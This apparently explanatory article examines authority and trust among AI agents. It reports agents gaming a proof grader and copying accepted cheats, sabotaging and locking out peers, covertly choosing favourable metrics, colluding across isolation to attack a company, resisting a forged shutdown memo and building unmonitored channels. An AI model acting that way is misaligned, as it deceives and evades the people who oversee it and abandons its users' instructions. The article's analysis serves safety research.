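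It is also unclear how typical these runs were. The bottom row implies an overall success rate of about 25%, but the best of the three models succeeded on only 11.7% of the hardest tasks in the main results, so the comparison probably covers only some of the runs. Liu and colleagues don't say how many. An agent that receives many messages may not be a leader in the ordinary sense, because the others might send it their data and then ignore its answer.

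Agreeing on a plan first was more promising. When the researchers added a round for the agents to discuss strategy before exchanging data, DeepSeek-V3.1's success rate rose from 11.5% to 17.8% on the hardest tasks and from 39.9% to 47.2% on the middle level. The agents chose the plan themselves, but in a planning round that the researchers had introduced.

A title seems to have little effect by itself. In Anthropic's experiment with swarms of agents that built games, naming one agent chief executive made little difference. Kim and colleagues' coordinator had much more control, because the software sent every worker's output through it. Agents can ignore a chief executive if they can get their information and have their work accepted without it.

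### When does a discussion need direction?

Leadership can also mean controlling a discussion, such as deciding whether it continues or ends. *Leadership as Coordination Control* (Kwak, 2026) turned three theories of human leadership into rules for teams of language models. Under transactional leadership, a critic accepts each agent's answer or sends it back for revision. A transformational leader sets a shared goal and tells each agent to explore a different approach. A situational leader reopens the discussion when the agents disagree, or when they agree on an answer for conflicting reasons, and otherwise moves towards a decision. All three are assigned leaders, since the agents can't choose or remove them.

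Kwak tested these rules with three models on four kinds of question, for 36 combinations of leader, model and question type. Each team's answers started from the same independent first vote, and leadership improved on that vote in only two combinations. Both involved Llama 4 Scout on questions about social norms, where the first majority was unreliable. On those questions, only the situational rule also did better than ordinary discussion without a leader, by 8 percentage points.

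The analysis separates two effects. "Recovery" is the chance that a team ends with the right answer after its first majority was wrong, and "breakage" is the chance that it ends with a wrong answer after its first majority was right. If the first majority is right with probability m, discussion changes the team's accuracy by

recovery × (1 − m) − breakage × m

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader's recovery rate is 30% and its breakage rate is 5%:

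| First majority right | Gained by recovery | Lost by breakage | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15.0 points | 2.5 points | +12.5 points |
| 80% | 6.0 points | 4.0 points | +2.0 points |
| 95% | 1.5 points | 4.8 points | −3.3 points |

With these rates, the same leader helps a group whose first majority is right less than 86% of the time and harms one whose first majority is right more often. This may partly explain why teams add so little once a single agent does well, though teams in Kim and colleagues' tasks also face disadvantages that the formula leaves out, such as having to use some of their reasoning on messages.

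The formula also explains why improving on the first vote isn't enough to justify a leader. If the agents would recover from 30% of their mistakes through discussion alone, a leader with the same recovery rate adds nothing unless it reduces breakage. Kwak therefore proposes that direction helps only if the first majority is unreliable, the team can find the right answer, and ordinary discussion doesn't already lead it there. Only one combination of model and questions supports the claim that direction helps under these conditions, so Kwak presents the account as a hypothesis. The many combinations where leadership made no difference fit it well.

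Kwak also tried a leader that chose arbitrarily among the same actions. It was no better than majority voting at recovering from mistakes. So when a leader did help, the benefit seems to have come from intervening at the right time rather than just from having a leader.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. A coordinator did well on financial analysis, where agents could research separate subjects and one agent could combine their reports. In Minecraft, dividing a short series of steps among several agents wasted effort. Sorting a large list overloaded any agent that tried to do it for the whole group. An average over such different tasks depends mostly on which ones the researchers chose.

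The studies also differ in who checks the work. Wang and colleagues' agents had a scoring program, so they could tell which solutions were better without a manager. Kim and colleagues' coordinator caught errors that nobody looked for when agents worked independently. If every agent can measure the result, a manager adds little as a judge and can still slow the others down.

The stronger a single agent is, the less a team can improve on it, but members of a leaderless group need enough ability to recognise good work and fit their own around it. The agents in Liu and colleagues' groups often failed at this even when they communicated freely. In 37.2% of the runs examined for failures, agents submitted answers before hearing from enough of the others. One did so after receiving data from only 28 of 100 agents.

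Early submissions like that one also bear on confidence, because an agent that can't tell whether it has enough information to answer is unlikely to judge well whether it should lead. But none of these studies measured how confident the influential agents were or whether their confidence was justified. Influence depended on scores in Wang and colleagues' forum, on finished work in Dochkina's fixed order, and on position for Kim and colleagues' coordinators. So even the good results for leaderless groups are not direct evidence for authority based on confidence.

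Dochkina's record of agents that chose to contribute nothing comes closest. In one experiment under the fixed order, 38 of 60 inactive agents had chosen to withdraw. Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew 8.6% of the time and GLM-5 0.8%, which Dochkina takes as a sign that Claude is better at judging its own competence. She doesn't report whether the work would have been worse if those agents had taken part, so we can't tell whether a model withdraws at the right moments or at random.

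A direct test would keep the agents, the tasks and the information they share the same, and change only how the leader is chosen. One group would have a permanent leader, another would follow its most confident member on each task, and a third would follow the member with the best record. A fourth would follow a leader picked at random, to separate the benefit of choosing well from the benefit of having any leader at all. In the software review, this test could show whether the company gains anything by letting the objector lead because it is 95% confident, or whether any of the three agents would lead just as well once they had all seen what happens at line 214.

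## What have large groups of agents done when left to govern themselves?

Wang and colleagues' leaderless teams could rely on a scoring program to show every agent which solutions were better. Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a larger group whose scoring program had a flaw, and described the run in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (September 2026). They asked 100 agents to prove 71 mathematical conjectures written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The problems ranged from easy exercises to unsolved questions.

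According to the technology site tbreak, all the agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same core instructions, but each had its own mathematical persona. They had no leader. They could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library, where the system stored every proof that the grading program accepted. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that the organisers would detect it and give it no credit.

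### How the false proofs spread

The grader looked for a few forbidden commands, checked that the agent hadn't altered the text of the conjecture, and confirmed that Lean could process the file. It didn't check that the conjecture still meant the same thing. After about an hour, when the group had genuinely solved 37 problems, an agent called prover-theta found that it could redefine the symbols in a conjecture without changing the text. A student could do the same by defining "prime" as "greater than one" and then proving that 15 is prime.

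Within 27 minutes, the group had "solved" the other 34 problems. The library did most of the spreading, as The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* recounts. Agents that went there to learn from good proofs found false ones, worked out the trick and saved it in their own notes. Paglieri and colleagues sorted the agents into four groups:

| Group | Agents | Conduct |
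|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | Used the false method despite the instructions |
| Converts | 5 | Held back at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24 | Refused to use it and objected |
| Unaware | 62 | Kept working on genuine proofs |

One agent converted after it saw false proofs enter the library unpunished and decided that the warning in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff". Others converted because of the scoring. The first accepted proof permanently closed a problem, so an honest agent could work on a proof for a long time and then lose the problem to a cheater.

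### What did the agents trust?

For an agent browsing the library, the only sign that a proof was reliable was that the grader had accepted it. The researchers had given the grader that role, so this trust was assigned, even though the group had no leader. None of the accounts of the run suggests that agents copied prover-theta because it sounded confident. Agents spread cheats by following the scores, whereas agents in Wang and colleagues' forum had spread real improvements that way.

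Agents also learned what they could get away with from what was accepted. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School tested this directly by giving agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so that correct code always failed it. The rules forbade writing code to fit the tests, but agents could report the fault instead. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

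Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' submissions. When the record included a cheat labelled "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work. In another experiment, Vaid added one line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, and copying fell from 96% to 68%.

The label doesn't explain everything, because 68% is still a large majority. When another language model reviewed the submissions, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid suggests that agents not only took the record as permission to cheat but also learned from it how to do so. Every honest solution failed the faulty test, and the cheat showed a way to pass it. A low rating can make agents doubt work without stopping them from copying it.

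How agents responded to an accepted cheat also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems with a single faulty test, so the percentages may not carry over to other work. But he changed one feature at a time, unlike in the DeepMind study.

### Why the objectors couldn't stop it

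The objectors found the false proofs in the same library that had spread them. One of them, prover-beta, examined the accepted files, told three peers that the proofs were fake, and stopped work in protest. Another, prover-rho, confirmed the flaw with a test file, declined to exploit it, posted a public warning, filed a report and quit. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, adds that prover-phi asked the organisers to revoke the cheaters' credit and reopen the problems. Several agents, including some that had cheated, proposed repairs to the grader.

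The warning from prover-rho was specific, and any peer could have checked it by running a similar test, so it was as good a basis for epistemic trust as the objection about line 214. But an agent that believed the warning could only refrain from cheating, not remove a false proof, reopen a problem or penalise anyone. Agents sent complaints to an address they believed reached the organisers, but nobody read them until the run had ended. The grader's verdict therefore stood, however many agents knew it was wrong. A vote might not have helped either, because most of the group never learned of the cheating.

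The objections in the DeepMind run also came late, because the grader accepted each false proof before any other agent could see it. In Vaid's experiments, warnings worked much less well once the record showed that a cheat had been accepted. After an honest agent sent a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the record didn't label the cheat, and 82% cheated if it already said "accepted". When an unlabelled record of six teammates included one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. A note in the record above the honest agent's own code, rather than in chat, made almost no difference.

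Paglieri and colleagues nevertheless oppose cutting off communication between agents. In a passage quoted by The Indian Express, they argue that agents without legitimate channels will set up unmonitored ones. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026), which reconstructs a case in which agents used a public wiki as an unmonitored channel, also distinguishes visible channels from hidden ones. Agents can use a visible channel both to cheat and to object to cheating, but when the channel is hidden, they can't see the behavior of other agents that leads them to object.

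That is a good argument for visible channels over hidden ones, but a shared record that exposes cheating can also spread it. Vaid's agents cheated only 7% of the time when they worked alone. Cheating spread even when no acceptance labels signalled approval. In networks of 256 agents without those labels, agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, against 2% for the rest. Warnings from honest agents kept the overall rate at 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% when those agents stayed silent.

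### Sanctions and collective rules

Paglieri and colleagues call the outcome "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity". They argue that enough agents cared about honest proofs, but the system gave them no way to act on that concern. Repairing the grader would not be enough, in their view, because cheats would find new exploits faster than they could be fixed. Drawing on Elinor Ostrom's studies of how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries, they treat the library as a shared resource that false proofs pollute. They propose graduated sanctions, procedures for settling disputes, and rules that the agents choose together.

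Graduated sanctions are penalties that rise with repeated violations. In an example from *From Firms to Computation* (2025), an agent that breaks the rules pays an extra penalty of

λk

where k is a running count of its violations and λ sets the size of each step. The count can fall again over time, which lets the group forgive an early mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a false proof earns 5 points, λ is 2, and the count includes the present offence. The first false proof leaves the agent 3 points ahead and the second 1 point ahead, while the third costs it a point. An agent that cares about its score therefore stops after two.

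But mild first penalties would have worked poorly in the DeepMind run. Fourteen agents used the false method, and if each had stopped after two false proofs, they could still have closed 28 of the 34 problems. Such penalties suit a village where everyone knows the offender and damage is slow, but a group of agents that can copy a trick within minutes also needs a way to undo the damage. Vaid suggests labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and letting honest agents get an acceptance reversed. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, proposes that corrections extend to later work that relied on the faulty finding. He also warns that an appeals procedure may repeat the original bias unless the agents hearing the appeal are independent.

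It isn't clear that agents would choose effective sanctions. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compares rules that agents agreed on by discussion with rules that an outside program found by trial and error. In one game, where players contribute to a common pool, the program arrived at a rule that players should spend one of their own tokens to punish anyone who had contributed less than 10. In one discussion, the agents instead required everyone to contribute at least 1% of their wealth and assumed that something would enforce this automatically, but nothing did. The paper concludes that self-governing groups are reluctant to make rules that punish their own members.

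Groups do better when software carries out what they decide. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents shared a fishery, discussed rules, wrote them as short programs and voted on them. The rules could fine or expel an agent that overfished. When fish were plentiful, self-government raised the share of groups that survived intact by 22.5 percentage points. When there were too few fish for all five agents to survive, the advantage disappeared.

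A binding vote can also commit a group to a mistake. The company Emergence AI ran eight virtual towns of ten agents each, most of them for about two weeks, and let the agents amend their town's constitution with 70% support. According to Inc. Russia, the researchers showed the agents a forged memo from the town's administrator, which claimed that a coming law would shut their world down. The agents did not verify the memo before acting in any of the towns. Within 78 minutes, the agents in the town running on Gemini had passed an act to preserve its heritage, and they later abolished its central bank. A few agents in the DeepSeek town later checked the memo and published a correction after two and three-quarter hours, but the false story kept circulating. These are the company's own results from one run of each town. The agents took the administrator's name as a sign of reliability, much as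 the coordinators deferred to a familiar model name.

Rules also cover only the activities that their designers foresaw. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) describes a system in which research agents apply for funding and other agents judge the applications. Its rules covered applications and reviews but not the shared computers. In one funded project, an agent found another laboratory's experiment running on those computers, mistook it for its own earlier work, and cited its results.

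The DeepMind study's figures describe one documented run. Paglieri and colleagues report the same split in other independent runs, but those runs don't show what a different model would do. No run gave the agents sanctions or a way to remove false proofs, so the study can't show whether these would have worked. Vaid's experiments support the parts of the diagnosis that say early warnings and reversed acceptances help, but they don't test a whole system of self-government.

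### Three agents with conflicting orders

The DeepMind agents had the same task, but in an experiment Anthropic reported in August 2026, three copies of one model had conflicting orders. Each copy had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours.

With every model tested, each agent quickly assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose and began to sabotage their work. The episodes that settled did so in one of three ways: one agent won by force, locking the others out of the machine; all but one withdrew; or all three agreed on a truce. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the episodes ended in a truce, while most of those with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

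More capable models weren't always more peaceful. The Mythos models often locked the others out before resolving the conflict, and in some episodes the winner then gave up its advantage and made a truce. Anthropic points out that a model better at carrying out its plans can also use force sooner.

In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their sabotage, explained the conflicting orders and asked a human to intervene. This served the users well because it returned the decision to the people entitled to make it. But in several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents settled the matter themselves by agreeing to compare how well the program performed in each language and give the project to the winner. The agent working in Rust expected to win and looked for measures that would favour Rust but seem neutral to the other agents. In its private reasoning, it reminded itself not to be seen "metric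 shopping". It won, and the other two agents gave up their users' instructions.

All three agents accepted the result, so the winner gained authority without force or an appointed judge. The outcome still failed two of the three users, because neither had agreed to the contest. A user might have asked for TypeScript because the company's engineers could maintain it, which a performance test would not have measured. An agent can tell its peers what its principal wants, but nobody had given these agents permission to agree to abandon those wishes.

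Anthropic counts an episode as a truce whenever all the agents agree to a resolution, including one decided by such a contest. The 98% therefore measures how often the agents agreed, and the share of episodes that served the users may be lower.

### A goal that nobody authorised

Agents can also agree on a goal that none of their principals holds. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation during a security evaluation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to learn how the evaluation was scored. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the group.

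The agents cooperated closely, and a study that measured only coordination would have rated this a success. Anderson notes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that one agent's justification for continuing was "peers doing it". He also found no public evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the attack, whereas 24 of DeepMind's 100 agents objected to a much smaller offence.

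Paglieri and colleagues favor the explanation that DeepMind's agents used open channels. But the two groups also formed differently. Anderson points out that OpenAI's agents were unlikely to find one another unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so few honest agents may have been there to object. DeepMind's researchers put all 100 agents in the group from the start. The comparison can't establish whether the open channels or the way the groups formed mattered more.

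### Copies judge alike

Agreement among peers seemed to influence the agents in these cases, but it is poor evidence when the peers run on the same model. Anthropic argues that copies of a model differ only in their context and the software around them, so copies in similar situations tend to do similar things. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, 18 gave their first code branch the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in separate runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

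Such similarity can cause harm even when no agent believes anything false. Agents that shared a limited system for running jobs all tried to get ahead by sending it repeated requests. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. In a pricing game, sellers that could not communicate still matched one another's prices to the penny.

DeepMind's agents seem to contradict this, because some copies of one model cheated and others became whistleblowers. Part of the explanation is that 62 of them never noticed the false method. But of the 38 that did, 14 used it and 24 refused, so copies can respond differently to the same discovery. Their personas and earlier work may have contributed to the difference. Vaid's agents, which met nearly identical situations, behaved much more uniformly. Almost all the GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated after seeing a cheat that had been accepted,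 and every Claude Opus 5.5 agent reported the fault. A group of copies may be reliably honest or reliably dishonest, but in both cases a second copy adds little as a check on the first.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how little. They had 15 open models estimate quantities that are hard to look up, and compared about 2.5 million answers to 529 questions. By the formula for correlated experts, thirty answers were worth the following number of independent ones:

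| Source of the answers | Correlation between errors | Independent answers that thirty are worth |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.906 | 1.10 |
| Different models | 0.591 | 1.65 |

The agents gave these answers before they had communicated, so they could not have copied one another. Each model tended to miss the same questions in the same direction every time. A team of thirty copies typically had 1.7% less error than a single copy. If the copies had made independent errors with no shared bias on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. Three rounds of debate narrowed the spread of answers within a team by 93% but left the shared error almost unchanged, so an observer might have mistaken the consensus for progress. The models were small, and estimation may be a harder case than a task where agents can test their answers.

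Törnberg recommends choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and recording each one's judgement before it sees the others'. Recording judgements separately prevents agents from copying one another, but choosing varied reviewers may not remove the mistakes they share. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten language models judged other models' answers, and even a unanimous verdict provided only about as much evidence as three and a half independent judges would. On one test, judges from the same family didn't share more errors than judges from different families. When Fortuna and Bertalanič mixed five models of similar accuracy, the error was 6.6% lower than in teams that each used only one of those models, but no mixture did better than the most accurate model.

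## Which decisions still need an assigned authority?

The three reviewers can't release the software change without the company's permission, however sure they are. Likewise, an agent can't charge its user's card for a cheap flight unless the user has allowed it to, even if it is 99.9% sure, and right, that the user would want the flight.

Google, PayPal and other companies introduced the Agent Payments Protocol in 2025. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) explains that each purchase under the protocol carries a signed "mandate" that records what the user authorised, such as a spending limit and the contents of the cart. The mandate proves that the agent had permission to buy, but not that it reasoned well about what to buy.

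Even in an emergency, confidence justifies acting without permission only if a shared rule allows it. Most people would excuse a passer-by who broke a car window to rescue a child from the heat, because they accept such a rule. A principal could give its agents a similar rule, but an attacker could then exploit it by inventing an emergency.

### How confident must an agent be?

Even an agent with permission to act needs enough confidence to justify acting. Suppose a decision brings a benefit B if the agent is right and a loss L if it is wrong. An agent that is right with probability p expects to gain pB − (1 − p)L, which is positive only if

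p > L / (B + L)

A well-calibrated agent could compare its confidence directly with this threshold. Others need evidence that the agent is right that often, and the simplest evidence is a run of decisions without a mistake. If the true error rate were 0.1%, the chance of n correct decisions in a row would be 0.999<sup>n</sup>, which falls below 5% only after 2,995 decisions. The same calculation for smaller losses gives:

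| Loss if wrong, for a benefit of 1 if right | Confidence needed | Error-free trials needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 14 |
| 19 | 95% | 59 |
| 99 | 99% | 299 |
| 999 | 99.9% | 2,995 |

An agent that makes one such decision a week would need almost 58 years to complete the trials in the last row, and one mistake would raise the number required to about 4,700. The trials would also have to be similar decisions by the same model, so replacing the model could mean starting again. Simulations can supply thousands of trials in a day, but they only show how the agent behaves in simulated cases.

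In the software review, suppose that the company gains 1 from releasing a sound change and loses 999 from releasing a security hole. It should then release the change only if the chance of a hole is below 0.1%. Raising the approvers' confidence from 80% to 82% lowered the group's estimate of that chance from 54% to 48%, which reversed the vote. The reversal shouldn't affect the release, because both estimates are hundreds of times higher than the 0.1% limit.

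This argument doesn't show that a person should decide instead, because an engineer who approves one release a week can't demonstrate an error rate of 0.1% either. A better response is to reduce the loss. If the company can withdraw a faulty change before it does much damage, L might fall from 999 to 19, and a little over a year of weekly releases without an error would be enough.

The company's authority matters more in setting B and L. Two agents can agree on the probability of a hole and still disagree about the release because they value the outcomes differently, and calibration can't correct that difference. For example, an agent whose principal gets the benefit while strangers bear most of the loss might count the loss as 4 and act at 80% confidence.

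### Five jobs that are hard to leave to peers

Agents don't need an authority to give them names. An agent can generate a cryptographic key and sign its messages, and anyone can check that two messages came from the holder of the same key. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, would also give each agent a lasting entry in a shared registry. These identifiers can link an agent to a track record, but they don't reveal whether one owner controls a hundred names, as in a Sybil attack, or who would pay for any damage. Someone has to tie the key to a person or company, and others have to trust whoever does so. Several competing issuers could do this, with each recipient choosing which to accept. Hu and Rong would accept pseudonyms in low-stakes work but require links to legal entities, or at least qualified pseudonyms, when the stakes are high.

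Peers can also pass permissions along. If the company lets the objector read a folder, it can let the objector share one file from that folder with another agent, without involving a coordinator. But peers can't pass along a permission that none of them had, so the first permission must come from the owner. The owner shouldn't have to approve every later step, because anyone who faces thousands of requests will soon approve them by reflex. It is more practical for the owner to set limits at the start, require each grant to be no broader than the one before, and keep the power to cancel the whole chain.

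Conflicts between principals are harder. In Anthropic's experiment with conflicting orders, some agents agreed to a contest that led two of them to abandon their users' instructions. Agents can bargain without a judge if each principal has told its agent what it may concede. If a buyer's agent may pay up to 100 and a seller's agent may accept 80 or more, they can settle on 90 by themselves. If the seller's minimum is 110, no price meets both limits, and the agents have to go back to their principals. Two companies have no common superior, so any authority over both would have to be one they accept, such as an arbitrator named in advance or a court.

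Agents can share the power to stop more easily than the other powers. If an unnecessary pause loses 1 unit of value and a justified one prevents a loss of 999, pausing is worthwhile once the chance of disaster exceeds 0.1%. One agent's modest doubt is then reason enough, and waiting for a vote would be a mistake. DeepMind's whistleblowers would have benefited from such a power, since they could only stop their own work. But if each of 100 agents independently raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless tasks, the group will halt 63% of them, and any agent could also cause a delay deliberately. The company could let any reviewer pause a release, leave it to an engineer to lift the pause, and withdraw the right from reviewers that misuse it. It would also need a way to stop the agents when they all want to continue, such as cancelling their credentials from a system they can't reach.

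Someone must be able to pay for the harm an agent causes. Peers can collect deposits, but fully covering a loss of 999 ties up 999 to earn a benefit of 1. Insurance avoids this by pooling the risk. But if an agent is wrong 0.1% of the time, the average loss is 0.999 per decision, which equals the agent's expected gain from being right. A fair premium would therefore take the whole benefit, and the insurer would still need the long record to know the error rate. Hu and Rong add that deposits work only if someone can reliably determine fault, and that an agent can build a good reputation on small transactions before cheating on a large one. For rare and serious harm, the company that deploys the agent is a better party to hold responsible, because it can compensate victims and change or withdraw the agent.

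### Authorities fail too

When one agent has the final say, the group adopts its mistakes. In the earlier group of five, letting the best member decide would have scored 2.7 percentage points lower than the weighted vote. A coordinator may also favour the wrong evidence, as when coordinators followed a familiar model name despite a contradiction from another agent. Peers can do much of the coordinator's checking themselves.

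Hu and Rong note that an authority that issues credentials may be compromised, negligent or controlled by someone else, and that relying on a few issuers creates choke points. If a credential takes too long to cancel, other agents may keep relying on it after its holder starts to misbehave.

A coordinator can also be overloaded. If each of 100 agents asks for approval once an hour and each request takes a minute to check, the coordinator has 100 minutes of work every hour. It must either let the queue grow or check less carefully. If it goes offline, all work that needs its approval stops.

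Dividing the authority among several approvers helps with some of this, though the company still has to choose them. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of taking over any one approver, independent of the others. If the company requires approval from two out of three, the attacker's chance of controlling a decision falls to 0.12%. Work can also continue when one approver is offline. But if the approvers are three copies of one model, the same attack may work on all three, which would bring the risk back to 2%.

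An authority can also decide in advance which actions are possible, so that it doesn't have to watch every action. Yao, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agent Network*, call this "baked-in" trust. They contrast it with "bolted-on" trust, where a monitor checks what agents do and tries to block anything unsafe. Their example is a request to find a person by social security number. A monitor has to recognise the number as sensitive and stop the search. In the baked-in design, the database doesn't make that field available to the agent, so the agent can't search by it. Formally, every permitted action taken in a safe state must lead to another safe state.

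A monitor can be late or mistaken, which a built-in guarantee avoids. But the guarantee is only as good as its definition of a safe state, and someone has to write that definition. Defining "no security holes" precisely enough for a system to make them impossible is much harder than denying reviewers the key that releases software, which is easy. The paper is a statement of principles and doesn't test a working network.

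### Six bases for trust between agents

Most practical proposals combine several reasons for trusting an agent. Hu and Rong compared the protocols available in November 2025 and identified six:

| Basis | What the listener relies on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The agent's description of itself | The description may be false |
| Brief | A credential, usually signed by an issuer | The issuer may be unreliable, or the credential out of date |
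| Proof | Cryptographic evidence of what the agent did | A correctly executed action can still be harmful |
| Stake | Collateral that the agent loses if it misbehaves | The penalty comes after the harm |
| Reputation | Ratings from earlier dealings | Raters can collude, and past conduct may not continue |
| Constraint | Technical limits on what the agent can do | Tight limits make the agent less useful |

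In this scheme, stated confidence counts as a claim. Hu and Rong would use claims to find candidates to check further, but would never base a critical decision on claims alone.

One proposal sets four tiers of control. For reading public information or drafting text, claims and any available credentials are enough. Small, reversible payments also require signed instructions, narrow permissions and perhaps a small deposit. For decisions with serious consequences, every transaction needs proof or agreement among several validators, and collateral or insurance to match the worst loss. Life-critical work also requires human oversight and hard limits that no agent can override. If an agent attempts something beyond its current tier, the platform requires the stronger checks first.

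Like the threshold L/(B + L), the tiers require more evidence as the possible loss increases. Whoever runs the platform still has to make the important decision of how to classify each action. Hu and Rong reached their recommendations by comparing designs and did not test whether a tiered system causes less harm than a simpler one.

### When trust exposes too much

High trust can weaken limits that should hold regardless of what an agent believes. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) studied this with pairs of agents, where one held sensitive information and the other asked for help with a task. In one scenario, a project manager's agent needed the team's total pay for a budget. The agent holding the records should have given only the total, but sometimes added names, salaries or home addresses.

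The researchers set the first agent's trust in the second to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and collected 1,488 exchanges across 19 scenarios. They measured how often an answer contained sensitive information beyond what the task required. With one of the three software frameworks they tested, the rates were:

| Model | Low trust | Medium trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
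| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

The rate also depended on the software. With DeepSeek at low trust, it was 12% in this framework and 38% in another. Requests that were urgent or outside the agreed task were more dangerous (41% on average) than open impersonation (20%).

Xu and colleagues conclude that trust raises both task success and exposure, which they call the Trust-Vulnerability Paradox. But their trust setting also controlled how strictly the agent guarded information and how much detail it gave, so the design accounts for some of the increase in exposure. The experiment shows how much these models disclose when a system relaxes its controls in the name of trust, not that trust formed through ordinary dealings has the same effect.

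The evidence that higher trust improves task success is weaker. The paper cites success rates for Llama of 5% and 22% at the lower settings and 71% at high trust. These are identical to its exposure rates, so they provide no separate evidence that the extra trust helped agents finish their work. A trade-off is plausible, since an agent that refuses every request is safe but useless. In the payroll case, however, the manager needed only the total, regardless of how much the other agent trusted it.

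Xu and colleagues tried two defences. The first divided the sensitive information among several agents so that none could reveal all of it. At high trust, this lowered exposure from 71% to 38% for Llama and from 50% to 39% for DeepSeek. At low trust, it raised exposure by about ten points, partly because the researchers counted some of the extra messages as slight exposure. The second defence added a guardian agent that checked answers before they were sent, which lowered the high-trust rates to 36% for Llama and 40% for DeepSeek. Over a third of the exchanges still revealed too much, so a company would do better to give the agent a tool that returns only totals.

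### Permissions that depend on a trust score

*Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) proposes to resolve the paradox by recalculating an agent's permissions after every interaction. Its main concern is a "sleeper", an agent that cooperates until it has gained enough trust to do damage.

A controller scores each agent separately on five aspects of trust: whether its statements are reliable, whether it cooperates, whether it keeps to its role, whether it is accountable to others, and whether it follows the institution's rules. Each score is a weighted share of the checks the agent has passed. Older results fade as in the beta reputation system, but each failure counts more than a success, for example, three times as much. With that weighting, an agent that passes 90% of its checks settles at a score of 0.75, and one that passes 30% settles at about 0.13.

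The controller then lowers any score that depends on another. If an agent's statements are unreliable, for example, its friendly behaviour should count for less. Next, it combines the adjusted scores using

combined trust = (w<sub>1</sub>T<sub>1</sub><sup>p</sup> + … + w<sub>5</sub>T<sub>5</sub><sup>p</sup>)<sup>1/p</sup>

where T<sub>1</sub> to T<sub>5</sub> are the adjusted scores, the weights w add up to 1 and p is negative. The more negative p is, the closer the result comes to the lowest of the five scores. The weights shift towards whichever aspect has recently caused the most harm. An agent keeps a permission only while its combined trust, and any individual scores that the permission requires, stay above set thresholds.

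Suppose a sleeper passes 93% of its behaviour checks, 30% of its reliability checks and 90% of the others. Its scores settle at 0.82 for behaviour, 0.13 for reliability and 0.75 for each of the other three. Their ordinary average is 0.64, enough for a permission with a threshold of 0.55. With equal weights and p at −6, however, the combined trust is at most 0.16, so the agent loses the permission. Nipu and colleagues prove more generally that if the other scores depend on one that has fallen to δ, the controller withdraws every permission whose threshold is above κδ, however agreeable the agent's behaviour. Here κ is the smallest weight raised to the power 1/p, or 1.31 in this example.

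The proof assumes that each aspect has a check that gives useful, though imperfect, information, that the designer knows which aspects depend on which others, and that whoever deploys the system sets the thresholds. The first assumption is the most demanding, because a controller that can't tell whether an agent's statements are true can't notice when they become unreliable. The guarantee also doesn't cover an agent that passes every check until it commits one disastrous act.

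The tests simulated one agent's scores and involved no language model. After the simulated agent's reliability collapsed, the controller withdrew its permission within 3.1 steps on average. With the settings used, three steps would typically lower the reliability score only from 0.75 to about 0.70, so the agent's combined trust must have been barely above the threshold while it was still honest. Two failed checks in a row would lower the reliability score by about as much, so an honest agent could lose the permission too. An honest agent that passes 90% of its checks has a 1% chance of failing both checks in any given pair. It could regain the permission as its score recovered, but the paper doesn't report how often honest agents would lose permissions.

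The controller in the simulation gives less weight to older results, so it never has more than about 67 checks' worth of evidence, while a decision that requires 99.9% reliability needs 3,000. The method suits frequent, reversible actions, where a quick response to bad behaviour is worth some false alarms. The deployer is still the assigned authority and chooses the checks, dependencies and thresholds, but doesn't have to approve every action.

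### Identity standards in late 2026

Systems like this need a reliable way to identify agents and cancel their permissions. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was still asking basic questions in its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*: what information an agent's identity should include, whether it should last beyond a single task, and how to issue, update and revoke the agent's keys.

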